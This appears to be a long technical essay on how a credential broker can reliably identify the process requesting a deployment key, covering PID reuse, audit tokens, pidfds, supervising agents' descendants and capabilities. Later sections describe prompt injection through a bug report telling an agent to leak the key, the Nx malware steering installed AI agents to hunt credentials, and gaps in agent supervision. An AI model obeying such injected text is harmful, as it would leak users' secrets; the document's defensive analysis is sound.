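The broker in the running example is in this position because it runs in the background and serves every program that connects. As a remedy, Quinn suggests setting signing requirements, known as *XPC peer constraints*, on each connection. For a service that runs in the user's own session, Quinn recommends using them in both directions, so that the client also checks the service.

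launchd does support a constraint on which program it starts. A developer can add one to the settings file of a background service, so that nobody can replace the service's program and keep the user's earlier approval. This protects the identity of the service, but does nothing to identify its clients.

### Watching everything an agent starts

In macOS 27, Apple added a way to follow an agent's descendants as they run. Endpoint Security notifies security programs, called clients, of events such as a process starting or opening a file. For some events, the client can allow or deny the operation before it happens. An ordinary client can observe every user's activity, so it must run as root and have the user's permission, through TCC, to access all files.

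Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* function creates a client that can observe and control only the descendants of the process that created it, whether they already exist or start later. The developer needs an entitlement from Apple, but the program needs neither root privileges nor TCC approval.

An Apple security engineer explains the reasoning in the forum thread *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*. If a user, Alice, creates such a client, it never shows her what another user, Bob, is doing, and it lets her block only processes she could already stop. The engineer describes the function as a way to create "dynamic sandboxes" and says "the primary use case we envision for this is agents", because their behaviour is unpredictable and hostile text can influence them.

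An Endpoint Security client normally has to respond within a deadline so that it does not block important system programs. A descendants client can extend the deadline because no system service will ever be among its descendants. This gives it time to prompt the user and wait for an answer while the agent's operation is on hold.

In *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*, Kevin Elliott, another Apple engineer, also names AI agents as the most obvious use. Elliott says a fixed sandbox without holes is hard to prepare when each agent needs different limits. Elliott expects developers to put the client in a background program or helper tool and advises against adding it to the middle of a large app.

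The client should be in a separate program that starts the agent, so that the whole agent is a descendant of the client. Apple's function lets a client control its descendants but only observe the process that created it. If Claude Code created the client, the client could block Claude Code's shell commands but not its built-in file tools, which run in Claude Code's own process.

For the deployment key, the user would start the build agent through such a supervisor, whose signature the broker already recognizes. The supervisor would record each process that the agent starts. When deploy.sh requests the key, the broker could query the supervisor to check whether PID 4187 belongs to the agent. This is better than tracing parent processes after the request, because the supervisor recorded the process when it started. However, the supervisor is another program that the user has to trust.

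An agent can cause activity outside its process subtree. If the agent opens an app through launchd, the app is not a descendant, and the client receives no events from it. Elliott notes that apps mostly work when a program starts them directly with fork and exec, which keeps them in the subtree, although Apple doesn't encourage this. The client also cannot observe XPC services that launchd starts or background services that were already running. If the agent asks one of these services to read a file, the client may be able to block the agent's request, but it cannot block the service's own file access.

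It is less clear what happens to a descendant whose parent exits. Apple's reference promises coverage of the entire subtree but does not mention this case, and developers have asked about it in Apple Developer Forums' *Endpoint Security*. One of them also tested what happens when the supervising programs stop, using a virtual machine with macOS 27.0 and System Integrity Protection turned off, and repeated the test 200 times. The agent-like processes kept running and could start new commands, even though the developer had chosen the setting that denies an operation when the client misses its deadline. Another post cites Apple's 2020 explanation that Endpoint Security allows an operation if no client has asked to authorise it.

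The broker can protect the deployment key in this situation by refusing requests whenever the connection to the supervisor is closed. It cannot protect files that the agent can open without the broker, so those still need a sandbox or a virtual machine that does not depend on the supervisor.

Getting the entitlement can also take time. On December 1, 2026, the developer of AI Device Guard, a program that protects Macs from unauthorised actions by agents, wrote on the Apple Developer Forums that Apple had not approved the entitlement for distribution after 62 days. Apple had already assigned the entitlement for development, so the developer could build the program but not ship it.

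## Process lifetime: whether it is still the same process

When the user approves the build agent, the broker checks a process that exists at that moment. If another request for the deployment key comes from PID 4120 three hours later, that PID may belong to a different program. The broker therefore has to establish that the later request comes from the approved process, not just from one with the same PID.

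### How PID 4120 can come to mean another program

A PID can lead to the wrong program because the kernel reuses numbers, and because exec replaces a process's program without changing its number.

Suppose the broker in the running example stores only the rule "PID 4120 may have the deployment key":

| Time | Event | Program with PID 4120 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user starts the build agent and approves it | Build agent |
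| 09:40 | The agent finishes its work and exits | None |
| 11:47 | The user runs the downloaded script, and the kernel gives its interpreter the free number | Interpreter running the script |
| 11:48 | The script asks for the deployment key | Interpreter running the script |

At 11:48 the broker finds an approval for PID 4120 and releases the key to the script. The same could happen without the process exiting. If the agent had used exec at 09:40 to replace itself with an ordinary shell, the shell would have kept PID 4120 and its approval.

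The kernel hands out PIDs in ascending order and starts again from the bottom when it runs out, so a rough formula gives the time until a number returns:

time until reuse ≈ number of possible PIDs / new processes per second

macOS has 99,999 possible PIDs, according to NoxKey. A Mac that starts ten processes per second returns to the same number after about 10,000 seconds, or 2 hours and 47 minutes. On Linux the limit is at most 2^22, or about 4.2 million, as Boccassi (2024), in *PID FDs*, notes, so the same rate gives almost five days. But any program can start new processes without special privileges, so an impostor does not have to wait for the machine's ordinary activity.

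A broker that checks the caller's signature on every request would refuse the script, because the interpreter does not satisfy the build agent's requirement. It would still accept a second copy of the build agent that got PID 4120. If the approved agent were itself a script, the broker might also accept any other script run by the same interpreter.

### Between the check and the release of the key

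Even a fresh check takes time, because the broker has to get a PID from the kernel, look up the program, test its signature and perhaps wait for the user to answer a prompt. If the process exits or calls exec during these steps, the broker may judge a request from one program by facts about another. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Don't Talk All at Once!*, an article by the Dutch security research team Computest Sector 7, gives it as the reason a service should not use a PID to authorise a request.

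To close the gap, the broker needs an identifier that cannot pass to another process, and it must use that identifier for every lookup. Just before releasing the key, it should also confirm that the process still exists and is running the same program. This check matters most when the user takes several minutes to answer the prompt.

### PID and start time

The simplest improvement is to store the process's start time with its PID. In the timeline, the script's interpreter started at 11:47, so it would not match an approval for a process that started at 09:00. NoxKey protects its approved sessions this way.

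The precision of a start-time comparison depends on how precisely the system records start times. *ProcessStartTimeHelper.cs*, a source file from Microsoft's .NET programming platform, gives that precision as about 10 milliseconds on Linux, 1 microsecond on macOS and 100 nanoseconds on Windows. Its comparison accepts a difference of up to 20 milliseconds to allow for rounding on Linux. An accidental match is still very unlikely, because the kernel normally goes through its whole range of PIDs before reusing one.

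Linux records the start time when fork creates the process, and exec does not change it. Checking the PID and start time together therefore detects a reused PID but not a replaced program. Two processes can also sometimes have the same PID and start time, so the pair does not uniquely identify a process.

### How polkit confused two processes

polkit is a Linux service that decides whether ordinary programs may perform administrative actions, such as starting and stopping system services. After the user enters an administrator's password, polkit can remember the approval for up to five minutes, which puts it in much the same position as the broker.

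In October 2018 Jann Horn of Google reported that another process could take over such an approval. *Compare PolkitUnixProcess uids for temporary authorizations* (Bícha, 2019) reproduces the report and the first fix. polkit compared each new caller's PID and start time with those of the approved process. Every two seconds it also checked whether a process with the expected start time still existed, and deleted the approval if none did.

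The cause was that the Linux kernel recorded a new process's start time before allocating its PID, and there could be a long delay between the two steps. A new process could therefore get its start time while the approved process was still alive, then get that process's PID after it exited. Both values matched those of the approved process, so polkit could not distinguish the two.

Colin Walters, a polkit developer, fixed this by making polkit compare the user IDs as well. The fix appeared in version 0.116 in April 2019, according to Debian's copy of polkit's release notes, *NEWS.md*. It stops one user from taking over another's approval, which was the main danger for polkit. It would not help the broker, because the build agent and the downloaded script both run as user 501. Linux now records the start time after allocating the PID, which removes this particular cause. Even so, polkit's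 developers added a warning to their code that the design was "now known broken", and later moved to a different kind of identifier.

### Audit tokens

On macOS the broker can use the audit token, a kernel record of eight numbers. Computest Sector 7 list them as a user ID for auditing, the effective and real user IDs, the effective and real group IDs, the PID, an audit session number and the PID's version number.

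The version number makes the token much more useful than a PID. It changes when the kernel creates a new process and also when a process replaces its program through exec, so a token identifies one program running in one process. With invented version numbers, the timeline becomes:

| Time | PID | Version | Match with the approved process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, build agent | 4120 | 7301 | Yes |
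| 09:40, if the agent turns into a shell | 4120 | 7955 | No |
| 11:48, downloaded script | 4120 | 107412 | No |

If the broker looks up a program's signature with an old token, the lookup fails because macOS finds no process with that PID and version. The broker can then refuse the request. A lookup by PID alone would return the signature of whatever program had that PID at the time.

The broker should compare the PID and version instead of all eight numbers, because some of the others can change legitimately. For example, a process with the necessary rights can change its own user ID. Such a change is a good reason to check the process again, but it does not mean another process has replaced it.

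An agent that restarts itself through exec after an update gets a new version number. The user may see one uninterrupted session, but the program may have changed, so the broker needs to check its signature before continuing the approval.

macOS has another candidate, a 64-bit number for each process that seems to remain unique until the machine restarts. nick, in *Access to process unique id*, asked in 2026 for a legitimate way to read it, because Apple keeps the interface private. A broker that relied on it could stop working after any system update.

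### A genuine token from the wrong sender

An audit token can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. In the macOS flaw CVE-2023-32405, which Computest Sector 7 discovered, a system service could check one program's request against another program's token.

The service, smd, installs helper programs that run as root. Programs communicate with it through XPC, which presents each connection as a channel between exactly two processes. Underneath, XPC uses Mach ports, which are kernel message queues that can accept messages from several senders. The kernel supplies the sender's audit token with every message. XPC copies this token to its record of the connection, replacing the token from the previous message.

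smd read the token from the connection, but only after it had passed the request to another part of the program for processing. If a message from a different process arrived in the meantime, smd judged the request by that process's token. A request from an ordinary program could therefore pass as one from a program running as root.

Apple fixed smd in macOS 13.4 by making it read the token from the message that contained the request. Computest Sector 7 had also reported the general problem, but Apple did not change XPC as a whole, and Computest Sector 7 found that the problem remained in macOS 14. It suggests that XPC could drop messages whose token does not match the one saved for the connection. Checks that a service makes before accepting a connection are safe, because XPC treats any further message at that stage as a separate connection request.

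The token must therefore belong to the message that the broker is judging. When the request for the deployment key arrives, the broker has to read the token from that message and keep the two together until it has decided. This takes some care, because Computest Sector 7 note that Apple's public XPC interface included neither the function for reading a connection's token nor the one for a message's token. Apple does publish SecCodeCreateWithXPCMessage, which returns the code object for the process that sent a particular message, so the broker can test the right signature without handling the token itself.

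### Linux process file descriptors

A *file descriptor* is a number that a program uses to refer to something the kernel has opened for it, usually a file. Linux also has descriptors for processes, called *pidfds*. A pidfd refers to the process itself, so it cannot refer to a different process if the kernel reuses the PID. After the process is gone, the kernel no longer returns a PID for the pidfd.

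The Linux man page *pidfd_open(2)* describes a call, available since Linux 5.3, that returns a pidfd for a given PID. If the process exits and its PID is reused just before the call, the pidfd will refer to the wrong process. A parent can avoid this problem for its own child because Linux normally doesn't reuse a dead child's PID until the parent collects its exit status. The parent can also request a pidfd in the same call that creates the child. The broker can't use either method because it did not start the agent.

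Linux 6.5 solved this by letting a program get a pidfd directly from a local socket:

| Socket feature | Process it refers to | Older feature that gives a PID |
|---|---|---|
| SO_PEERPIDFD | The one that opened the connection | SO_PEERCRED |
| SCM_PIDFD | The one that sent a particular message | SCM_CREDENTIALS |

*Merge branch 'SCM_PIDFD-SCM_PEERPIDFD'* (Miller) records the developers' reasons for the new features. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote that services which identified clients by PID could reduce the risk of PID reuse, but that "the race isn't fully fixable". A client could already send a pidfd in a message, but the service would then have to prove that the pidfd referred to the client. With the new features, the kernel supplies the pidfd and the client needs no changes, so the broker can use them with any vendor's agent.

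SCM_PIDFD is the better choice for the deployment key. A broker that used SO_PEERPIDFD would risk repeating smd's mistake in another form, because the process that opened the connection may not have sent the latest message.

A Linux broker could then proceed as follows:

1. When the user approves the agent, the broker stores the agent's pidfd and keeps it open.
2. When a request arrives, the broker gets the sender's pidfd with the message and checks that both refer to the same process. Linux 6.9 and later support a direct comparison.
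3. It gets the PID from the pidfd and reads the user ID and executable path from the /proc entry for that PID.
4. It gets the PID from the pidfd again. If the process has gone, it discards what it read and refuses the request.

polkit makes a similar double check. Boccassi (2023), in *polkitd*, changed it to store a pidfd in place of the PID and to look up the PID only when needed. The lookup fails on purpose if the process has disappeared. At first polkit still had to create the pidfd from a PID, which Boccassi acknowledged did not close the gap completely. D-Bus, the messaging system through which most programs reach polkit, has since begun to supply pidfds. *Use PID FD if available from SO_PEERPIDFD, and return it via GetConnectionCredentials()* shows that it passes one on only if it came from SO_PEERPIDFD. polkit adopted pidfds in version 124, released in January 2024, about five years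 after the first fix.

A pidfd does not reveal that a process has called exec, and in this respect it is weaker than an audit token. Boccassi's *Enforce that calling CheckAuthorization() with pidfd also is passed a uid* addresses one consequence. If a process execs a set-user-ID program after making a request, polkit might look up a different user ID from the one the process had when it made the request. polkit therefore rejects a pidfd that arrives without a user ID, because a service that can get the pidfd from a socket can get the user ID there too. Linux sockets do not supply the executable path in the same way, so the broker has to read it afterwards, and the process may have called exec by then.

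Older kernels are another difficulty. A Manjaro user reported in *Polkit auth broken after update* (January 2026) that authentication had stopped working after an update to polkit 127. The machine ran Linux 5.15, and its log showed that pidfd support was missing. Linux 5.15 does have pidfd_open, so the missing part was probably the socket feature added in version 6.5. A broker on such a machine can fall back on the PID and start time for minor permissions, but asking the user at every request would be safer for a deployment key.

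### Process handles on Windows

Windows programs have long referred to processes through *handles*, which are references to objects that the kernel manages. Microsoft's *Process Handles and Identifiers* explains that a process handle stays valid until the program closes it, even if the process has ended.

An open handle also prevents Windows from reusing the PID. Microsoft's *PROCESS_INFORMATION structure* states that a PID remains valid until every handle to the process is closed and Windows has freed the process object, its internal record of the process. Raymond Chen (2011) explains in *When does a process ID become available for reuse?* that anyone with a handle can still check whether the process has finished and what its exit code was. Windows therefore has to keep the process object, which contains this information, and the PID belongs to that object.

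A Windows broker should open a handle to the agent when the user approves it and keep the handle open until the approval ends. If the broker starts from a PID, it gets the handle by calling OpenProcess. As with pidfd_open, the PID could be reused just before the call, so the broker has to check the process's program and start time through the handle before relying on it. Windows has no counterpart to exec, so the process keeps the program file it started with, although other software with enough rights can insert code into the process.

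### Recording the agent's identity before it runs

All these methods start from a process that has already contacted the broker. In the 2026 forum thread *Supported public API to prebind a macOS process occurrence*, a developer asked Apple whether a launcher could record a process's identity before the process sent anything, and later match an incoming message to that record.

The developer needed to distinguish two running copies of the same signed program, and also wanted to detect exec, PID reuse and messages relayed through another process. A secret token in the process's first message would not have been enough, because the launcher would have no record from before that message to check the sender against.

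Quinn, the Apple engineer who answered, called the audit token the "canonical identifier for this sort of comparison". If the launcher starts the process itself, Quinn explained, it can use this procedure:

1. It asks macOS to create the process in a suspended state, so that the process exists but has not yet run any of its own code. The process cannot have sent a message, and its PID cannot pass to another process.
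2. It uses the PID to read the process's audit token from the kernel.
3. It stores the token and lets the process run.
4. When a Mach message arrives later, it compares the stored token with the one that the kernel attached to the message.

In the running example, a launcher could start the build agent this way and give the token to the broker. The broker could then identify the process the user meant before that process made its first request. The procedure is less suitable for an app that the user opens from Finder, because the launcher does not create that process.

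Quinn warned that the developer was on "very thin compatibility ice". The functions are available to developers but depend closely on how the kernel works, so a future version of macOS may break them, and Apple cannot promise a replacement. Quinn suggested that es_new_descendants_client, the macOS 27 function for supervising a program's descendants, might be better if the developer mainly wanted to follow child processes. That function seems safer for a product that many people will install, although it needs an entitlement from Apple. The suspended launch is easier to justify inside one company, where the same team can test each macOS update before installing it.

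### Two copies of the same agent

Suppose the user runs the build agent in two windows. One copy is preparing a release and has approval for the deployment key. The other is examining source code from a stranger, which may contain text that tells the agent to request the key. The broker sees these facts:

| Fact | Copy preparing the release | Copy examining the stranger's code |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | 501 | 501 |
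| Executable path | /opt/example/agent | /opt/example/agent |
| Signing identifier | com.example.agent | com.example.agent |
| Team ID | EXAMPLE123 | EXAMPLE123 |
| PID and version | 4120, 7301 | 4302, 7688 |
| Start time | 09:00 | 09:25 |

The signature check gives the same result for both copies, so its likelihood ratio between them is 1. A cdhash would also match both, because they are running the same build. Only the last two rows distinguish the approved session from the other one. For an approval to cover one running instance rather than every copy of the program, the broker has to store an identifier for that instance.

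This also affects requests from child processes. If a shell requests the key and the broker checks only whether an ancestor has the build agent's signature, a script started by either copy will pass. The broker should compare the ancestor's audit token or pidfd with the stored one, so it accepts only scripts that descend from PID 4120, version 7301.

### When an approval ends

The broker can delete an approval for one process when that process exits. A code signature doesn't provide this end point, because the program has the same signature the next time it runs.

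The broker can have the operating system notify it when the process exits, instead of checking repeatedly. On Linux it can wait on the pidfd, and on Windows it can wait on a handle to the process. macOS has a similar notification, but the broker registers for it by PID, so it should confirm the audit token after registering in case the process exited just before. A closed connection is a less reliable sign of exit, because the agent may close it and keep running, or a child process may hold a copy that keeps it open after the agent exits.

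Some agents run for days, so the broker also needs a time limit. The password manager 1Password, for example, asks the user to approve its command-line tool with a fingerprint or similar check in each new terminal window or tab. According to 1Password, the approval ends after ten minutes without use, after twelve hours even with continued use, or when the user signs out or locks the app.

On macOS and Linux, 1Password attaches this approval to the terminal session and its start time rather than to one process. Each command a person types starts a new process, so this saves the user from approving every command separately. But the downloaded script could then use an approval that the user gave for another command in the same window. polkit made a similar compromise in version 127, released in December 2025. A new process can now reuse a remembered approval if it has the same user, parent process,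 terminal and control group (a set of processes that Linux manages together) as the approved one.

Approvals tied to a terminal session are awkward for agents, which may run each command in a new session. Nous Research, which develops the Hermes agent, recommends running the 1Password sign-in and all later secret operations inside one tmux session, which stays open in the background. Its instructions add that this is unnecessary with a service account token, which "persists across terminal calls automatically". Users tired of repeated prompts may well choose the token, which keeps working after the agent exits, whichever process presents it.

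The broker can avoid both problems by attaching the approval to the agent's own process. PID 4120 stays alive while the agent runs successive commands, so its descendants can share a single approval. A script started elsewhere in the same terminal cannot use that approval. When the agent exits, the broker stops accepting requests from any remaining descendants. It cannot take back a key it has already released, because a descendant may have kept a copy. A deployment key that expires after a few minutes limits how long such a copy is useful.

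## What a correctly identified program does not tell you

Suppose the broker in the running example has correctly established which program is requesting the deployment key, who signed it, where its file is, what started it, and that it is the process the user approved this morning. The broker may still not have established whose code the program is running, whose instructions it is following, or which of its tasks needs the key.

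### Agents that run as Node or Python

If the build agent's publisher distributed it as a JavaScript file, its process would run Node. As with the shell that runs deploy.sh, the path and signature would be the interpreter's, and so the same for every script it runs. A match would therefore not help distinguish the agent from an impostor written in JavaScript (the likelihood ratio is 1).

OpenClaw warns its users about this in its advice on Accessibility, the Mac permission for controlling other programs. If a shared copy of Node has this permission, any JavaScript package that runs through that copy may gain control of the user's apps. It tells users to treat a "node" entry in System Settings as permission for Node as a whole, and to remove the entry if they added it by accident. OpenClaw recommends giving the permission to a signed helper that has its own bundle identifier, such as its Mac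 app.

OpenClaw cannot follow this advice everywhere, because its gateway often runs under Node. On recent versions of macOS, the gateway may need a separate permission to reach other devices on the local network. OpenClaw's instructions for granting it are to find the Node executable that runs the gateway and allow the matching entry. Other scripts that use the same executable presumably gain local network access too.

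A broker could try to identify the script instead of the interpreter. The kernel keeps the arguments a process started with, which usually include the script's path. However, whoever starts the process chooses the arguments, and the file may have changed since the interpreter read it.

A program that starts the script itself has an advantage, because it can check the file just before running it. According to the *v2026.8.1* release notes, OpenClaw does this for approved commands that run scripts, comparing the script's contents with the version the user reviewed. OpenClaw acknowledges that the interpreter and changing dependencies can still introduce other behaviour. A short script may load many packages, and a new version of any of them can change what the script does.

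The publisher can solve most of this by building the agent as its own executable. The signed file then contains the agent's code, and someone else's script cannot get that signature by running under Node. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the Claude Code command-line tool began to start a native binary in version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026. Anthropic says that installing it through npm, Node's package manager, provides the same binary, which runs without Node.

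The macOS binary has a signature from "Anthropic PBC", and Apple has notarized it. The Windows binary has a similar signature. The Linux binaries are unsigned, but Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums for each release, so a Linux broker could compare the running program's hash with that list.

Even a native binary can run code that its publisher never saw. Claude Code loads extensions called mods, and Claude can write new ones during a session. Anthropic says that since November 9, 2026, mods written by Claude turn on without a user prompt in two of the agent's permission modes. If such a mod runs inside the agent's process, its requests are attributed to Anthropic's Team ID, as a plug-in's would be, and library validation does not stop it.

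### Credentials that an agent reads through a shared tool

An agent may use another program to fetch a secret. The secret store then identifies that program, which may be a tool that any user on the machine can run.

For example, Anthropic's *Authentication* says that Claude Code keeps its login credentials in the macOS keychain or, if the keychain rejects them, in a file that only the user's account can read. It does not name the program that puts them there. *Skipping the lock*, by the security company Silverfort, reports that Claude Code 2.1.185 creates its keychain item by running a command-line tool that Apple supplies with macOS.

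The keychain therefore trusts Apple's tool to read the item again, and any process under the user's account can run that tool. The keychain correctly identifies the tool but does not check whether Claude Code or a downloaded script is using it.

Anthropic's desktop app protects the same kind of secret differently:

| | Claude Code 2.1.185 | Claude Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| What the keychain holds | The login tokens | A key that decrypts the tokens, which are in a separate file |
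| Which program can read it without a prompt | Apple's keychain tool | The signed Claude app |
| What happens when another of the user's programs tries | It can get the tokens through Apple's tool | macOS asks for the login password |

Silverfort proposes that Claude Code create the keychain item through Apple's programming interface and tie it to Claude Code's own signature. This works only if the agent has its own signed binary. If Claude Code still ran under Node, the keychain would tie the item to Node, and other Node scripts could read it. An answer in the Apple forum thread *Calling SecKeychainUnlock with a locked keychain and an invalid password returns errSecSuccess* also calls using command-line tools instead of a programming interface "usually a bad option", though the thread concerns a different keychain task.

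The remedy would inconvenience users of some harmless programs. docs.rs' *ai-usagebar 0.5.0* documents a small program that shows people how much of their AI subscriptions they have used. The program reads Claude Code's keychain item through the same Apple tool, so its developer didn't have to add a Mac-only software library. After the change, its users would probably have to approve a prompt.

A keychain prompt gives users a chance to learn which program is asking, but the name it shows may not be enough. *Claude Code Keychain Prompt Keeps Reappearing on macOS (ACL Invalidation)* (2026) describes a Mac where prompts for Claude Code's keychain item listed the requester as "security", the name of Apple's tool. A user who saw that prompt could not tell whether Claude Code or something else had caused it.

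Anthropic does not consider the arrangement a vulnerability. In June 2026, it closed Silverfort's report 19 minutes after receiving it, on the grounds that it fully trusts programs running as the same user. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) describes the reasoning, which is that malicious code in the user's account could wait for Claude Code to use the token, or capture the password the user types into a prompt.

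This argument is good for malware that stays on the machine, but weaker for a script that runs once and takes whatever it can find, which Expert Insights describes as the most common form of credential theft. A password prompt would stop such a script. Anthropic later told Silverfort that it was tracking a tighter access rule as an improvement "worth making". Claude Desktop already has such a rule, so the change should take fairly little work.

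Until then, Silverfort advises security teams to check what started Apple's tool, because legitimate reads trace back to Claude Code. A broker that receives requests through a shared tool can make the same check before it releases a secret.

### The confused deputy

A program can also use its own authority for somebody else's purposes. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

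Tymshare had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

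The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had done what its programmers intended. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each write.

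The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. A check for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

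### Prompt injection

An AI agent has the same problem when it reads text from other people. Suppose the build agent reads a bug report before publishing a release, and the report contains an instruction for agents to fetch the deployment key and post it in a reply. If the model follows this instruction, the request for the key comes from the approved process, with the right signature, path and audit token. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as information.

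Suppose one in fifty of the approved agent's requests results from injected text. The odds that a request serves the user are then 49:1. Requests that result from injected text pass every process check as often as the others, so each check has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model does not separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it has received. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and should limit what a confused agent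 can do. Anthropic likewise advises against feeding untrusted content directly to Claude Code and acknowledges that no system is "completely immune to all attacks".

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, after reading a stranger's bug report, the build agent could do only what the stranger may do, so it could not get the deployment key.

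The broker cannot apply this rule alone, because the kernel has no record of what a model has read. The agent's software would have to track and report that. Alternatively, the user could have a separate, unapproved process read the bug reports. The broker can distinguish the two processes, but this protection fails if the unapproved process passes the injected instruction to the approved one, for instance in a summary.

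Checking that a language model is taking part would not show whether it is following injected instructions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, and proposes reading-comprehension challenges to detect this. The eight language models tested answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. The challenges may help a service keep out simple scripts, but an agent following injected instructions would pass too, because it is still a language model.

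### Malicious code that used the agents already installed

Software on the user's machine can also give an agent its instructions. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Nx had more than 3.5 million weekly downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious nx packages in s1ngularity* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) states that the malicious code searched the file system, collected credentials and posted them to GitHub under the victims' own accounts.

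Part of the search used the victims' own AI tools. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that a script ran as soon as someone installed the package, looked for command-line agents for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted those agents to find sensitive files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* calls this probably one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants this way.

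These were the genuine agents that developers had installed, so checking the publisher would have found nothing wrong. The malware already ran as the user and could read the user's files, so the agents mainly gave it a flexible way to search. It could gain much more from an agent with access to something other programs cannot read. If the broker released the deployment key to any copy of the build agent, malicious code could start a copy and tell it to fetch the key. The search through parent processes would not expose this, because it stops at the agent, before reaching the program that started it.

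Approving a single running instance does stop this, because the malware's copy has a different audit token. It does not protect against malicious text that reaches the approved process itself, as in the bug report.

### Several tasks in one process

Separate approvals for separate processes also depend on each process doing only one job. But the build agent could prepare a release and examine a stranger's code in the same process. Both tasks would then have the same PID, version number, signature and parent, so the broker could not use these to tell which task the request for the key came from.

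CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* argues that an "instance" of an agent is better understood as a particular task or session than as a running process. The same software may work for many users, each with different permissions. For example, an agent that handles personnel cases may have general access to salary data, but when working on one employee's case, it should see only that employee's salary.

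CrowdStrike notes that the OAuth access tokens used by online services can identify an agent's type through its client ID, but have no standard field for the agent instance or its relationship with the user. Each service may therefore record this information differently or leave it out, and may then grant more access than a task needs.

The agent's own software can often distinguish between its tasks. Claude Code supports subagents, which handle parts of a larger job, and plugin hooks, which are code that can inspect and refuse an action. In October 2026 Anthropic added an agent ID to the permission checks that these hooks receive, so a hook can identify whether a check came from a subagent or the main session.

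An agent could send such an ID to the broker with its request. The ID would still be an agent label, but it would be more credible than a name from an unknown program because the broker would have checked the publisher of the program that sent it. However, if injected text or a faulty plugin got control of the code that reports the ID, the correctly identified program would send the broker the wrong ID.

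### Authority that travels with the request

Some security researchers object that a program's identity is the wrong basis for these decisions. They would instead attach authority to each request with a *capability*, an unforgeable reference to a resource that also gives its holder permission to use it.

Hardy proposed that Tymshare give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and that the user supply one for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not supply one. The compiler would not need general permission for SYSX, and nobody would have to write a rule about file names.

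Unix already offers something similar. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* treat an open file descriptor as a capability. A launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler cannot get another file by guessing a descriptor's number, because a process has to inherit a descriptor or receive it from another process.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's argument to AI agents and expects them to multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. This suggests that a broker cannot turn one into the other just by keeping a more detailed list of approved programs.

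For the deployment key, a capability could work like this:

1. The user asks a trusted launcher to publish version 4.2 of the company's software.
2. The launcher gets a capability from the broker that allows its holder to publish version 4.2 once, within ten minutes.
3. The launcher gives the capability to the build agent, which passes it to deploy.sh.
4. The script presents the capability, and the broker publishes the release without revealing the deployment key.

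The broker no longer needs to work out whether the shell running deploy.sh descends from the agent. And if a bug report contains an instruction to fetch the deployment key, the agent can't carry it out, because it has no capability for the key itself.

Capabilities help less if the injected text affects what goes into the release. The text could lead the agent to put harmful code into version 4.2, which the capability would then allow it to publish. An agent with several capabilities may also use the wrong one. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code would choose the capability for each file, whereas an agent's model may choose based on text that includes the stranger's instructions. Two tasks in one process can also share memory, so the agent's software has to keep their capabilities separate.

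### Who may receive a capability

Defenders of identity checks can reply that somebody has to decide which process gets a capability in the first place. If the launcher gave one to any process that called itself "build-agent", the downloaded script could get it. The launcher can check the signature and audit token to make sure the capability goes to the intended process.

Theft is another reason to keep checking identity. If a capability is just a secret string, anyone who copies it can use it. Claude Code's login token has this weakness. Silverfort copied one to another machine and used it to act as the original user. An open file descriptor is safer because the kernel controls who receives it, but it works only on the local machine. A remote service can tie a capability to a cryptographic key and require the holder to prove it has the key.

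Programs should use their authority through narrow capabilities, as the advocates of capabilities argue. A narrow capability prevents Hardy's accident and can separate tasks that look identical to the kernel. But the defenders of identity are right that granting this authority should depend on identity, and that the system should record which principal received it.

1Password combines the two in its integration with Claude's desktop app, which lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing the passwords:

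1. The Claude app pairs with 1Password once. 1Password checks that the app has a valid signature from Anthropic's Apple developer team and is on its list of trusted partners, and the user confirms the pairing.
2. When a new agent session starts, Claude gives 1Password an identifier for it. 1Password issues cryptographic credentials for that session.
3. Each request must prove that it comes from a session with the right keys. 1Password treats the agent's description of what it needs as an untrusted claim, and uses it only to find matching items and to show the user.
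4. The user chooses which items to release. Only that session can use them, and 1Password discards them when the session ends or after nine hours at most.

This design can separate two sessions in the same app without relying on their PIDs, but 1Password must trust the Claude app to identify its sessions correctly, which 1Password lists as an accepted risk. A compromised app could request passwords under a false session name, but the user would still have to approve each release of a password.

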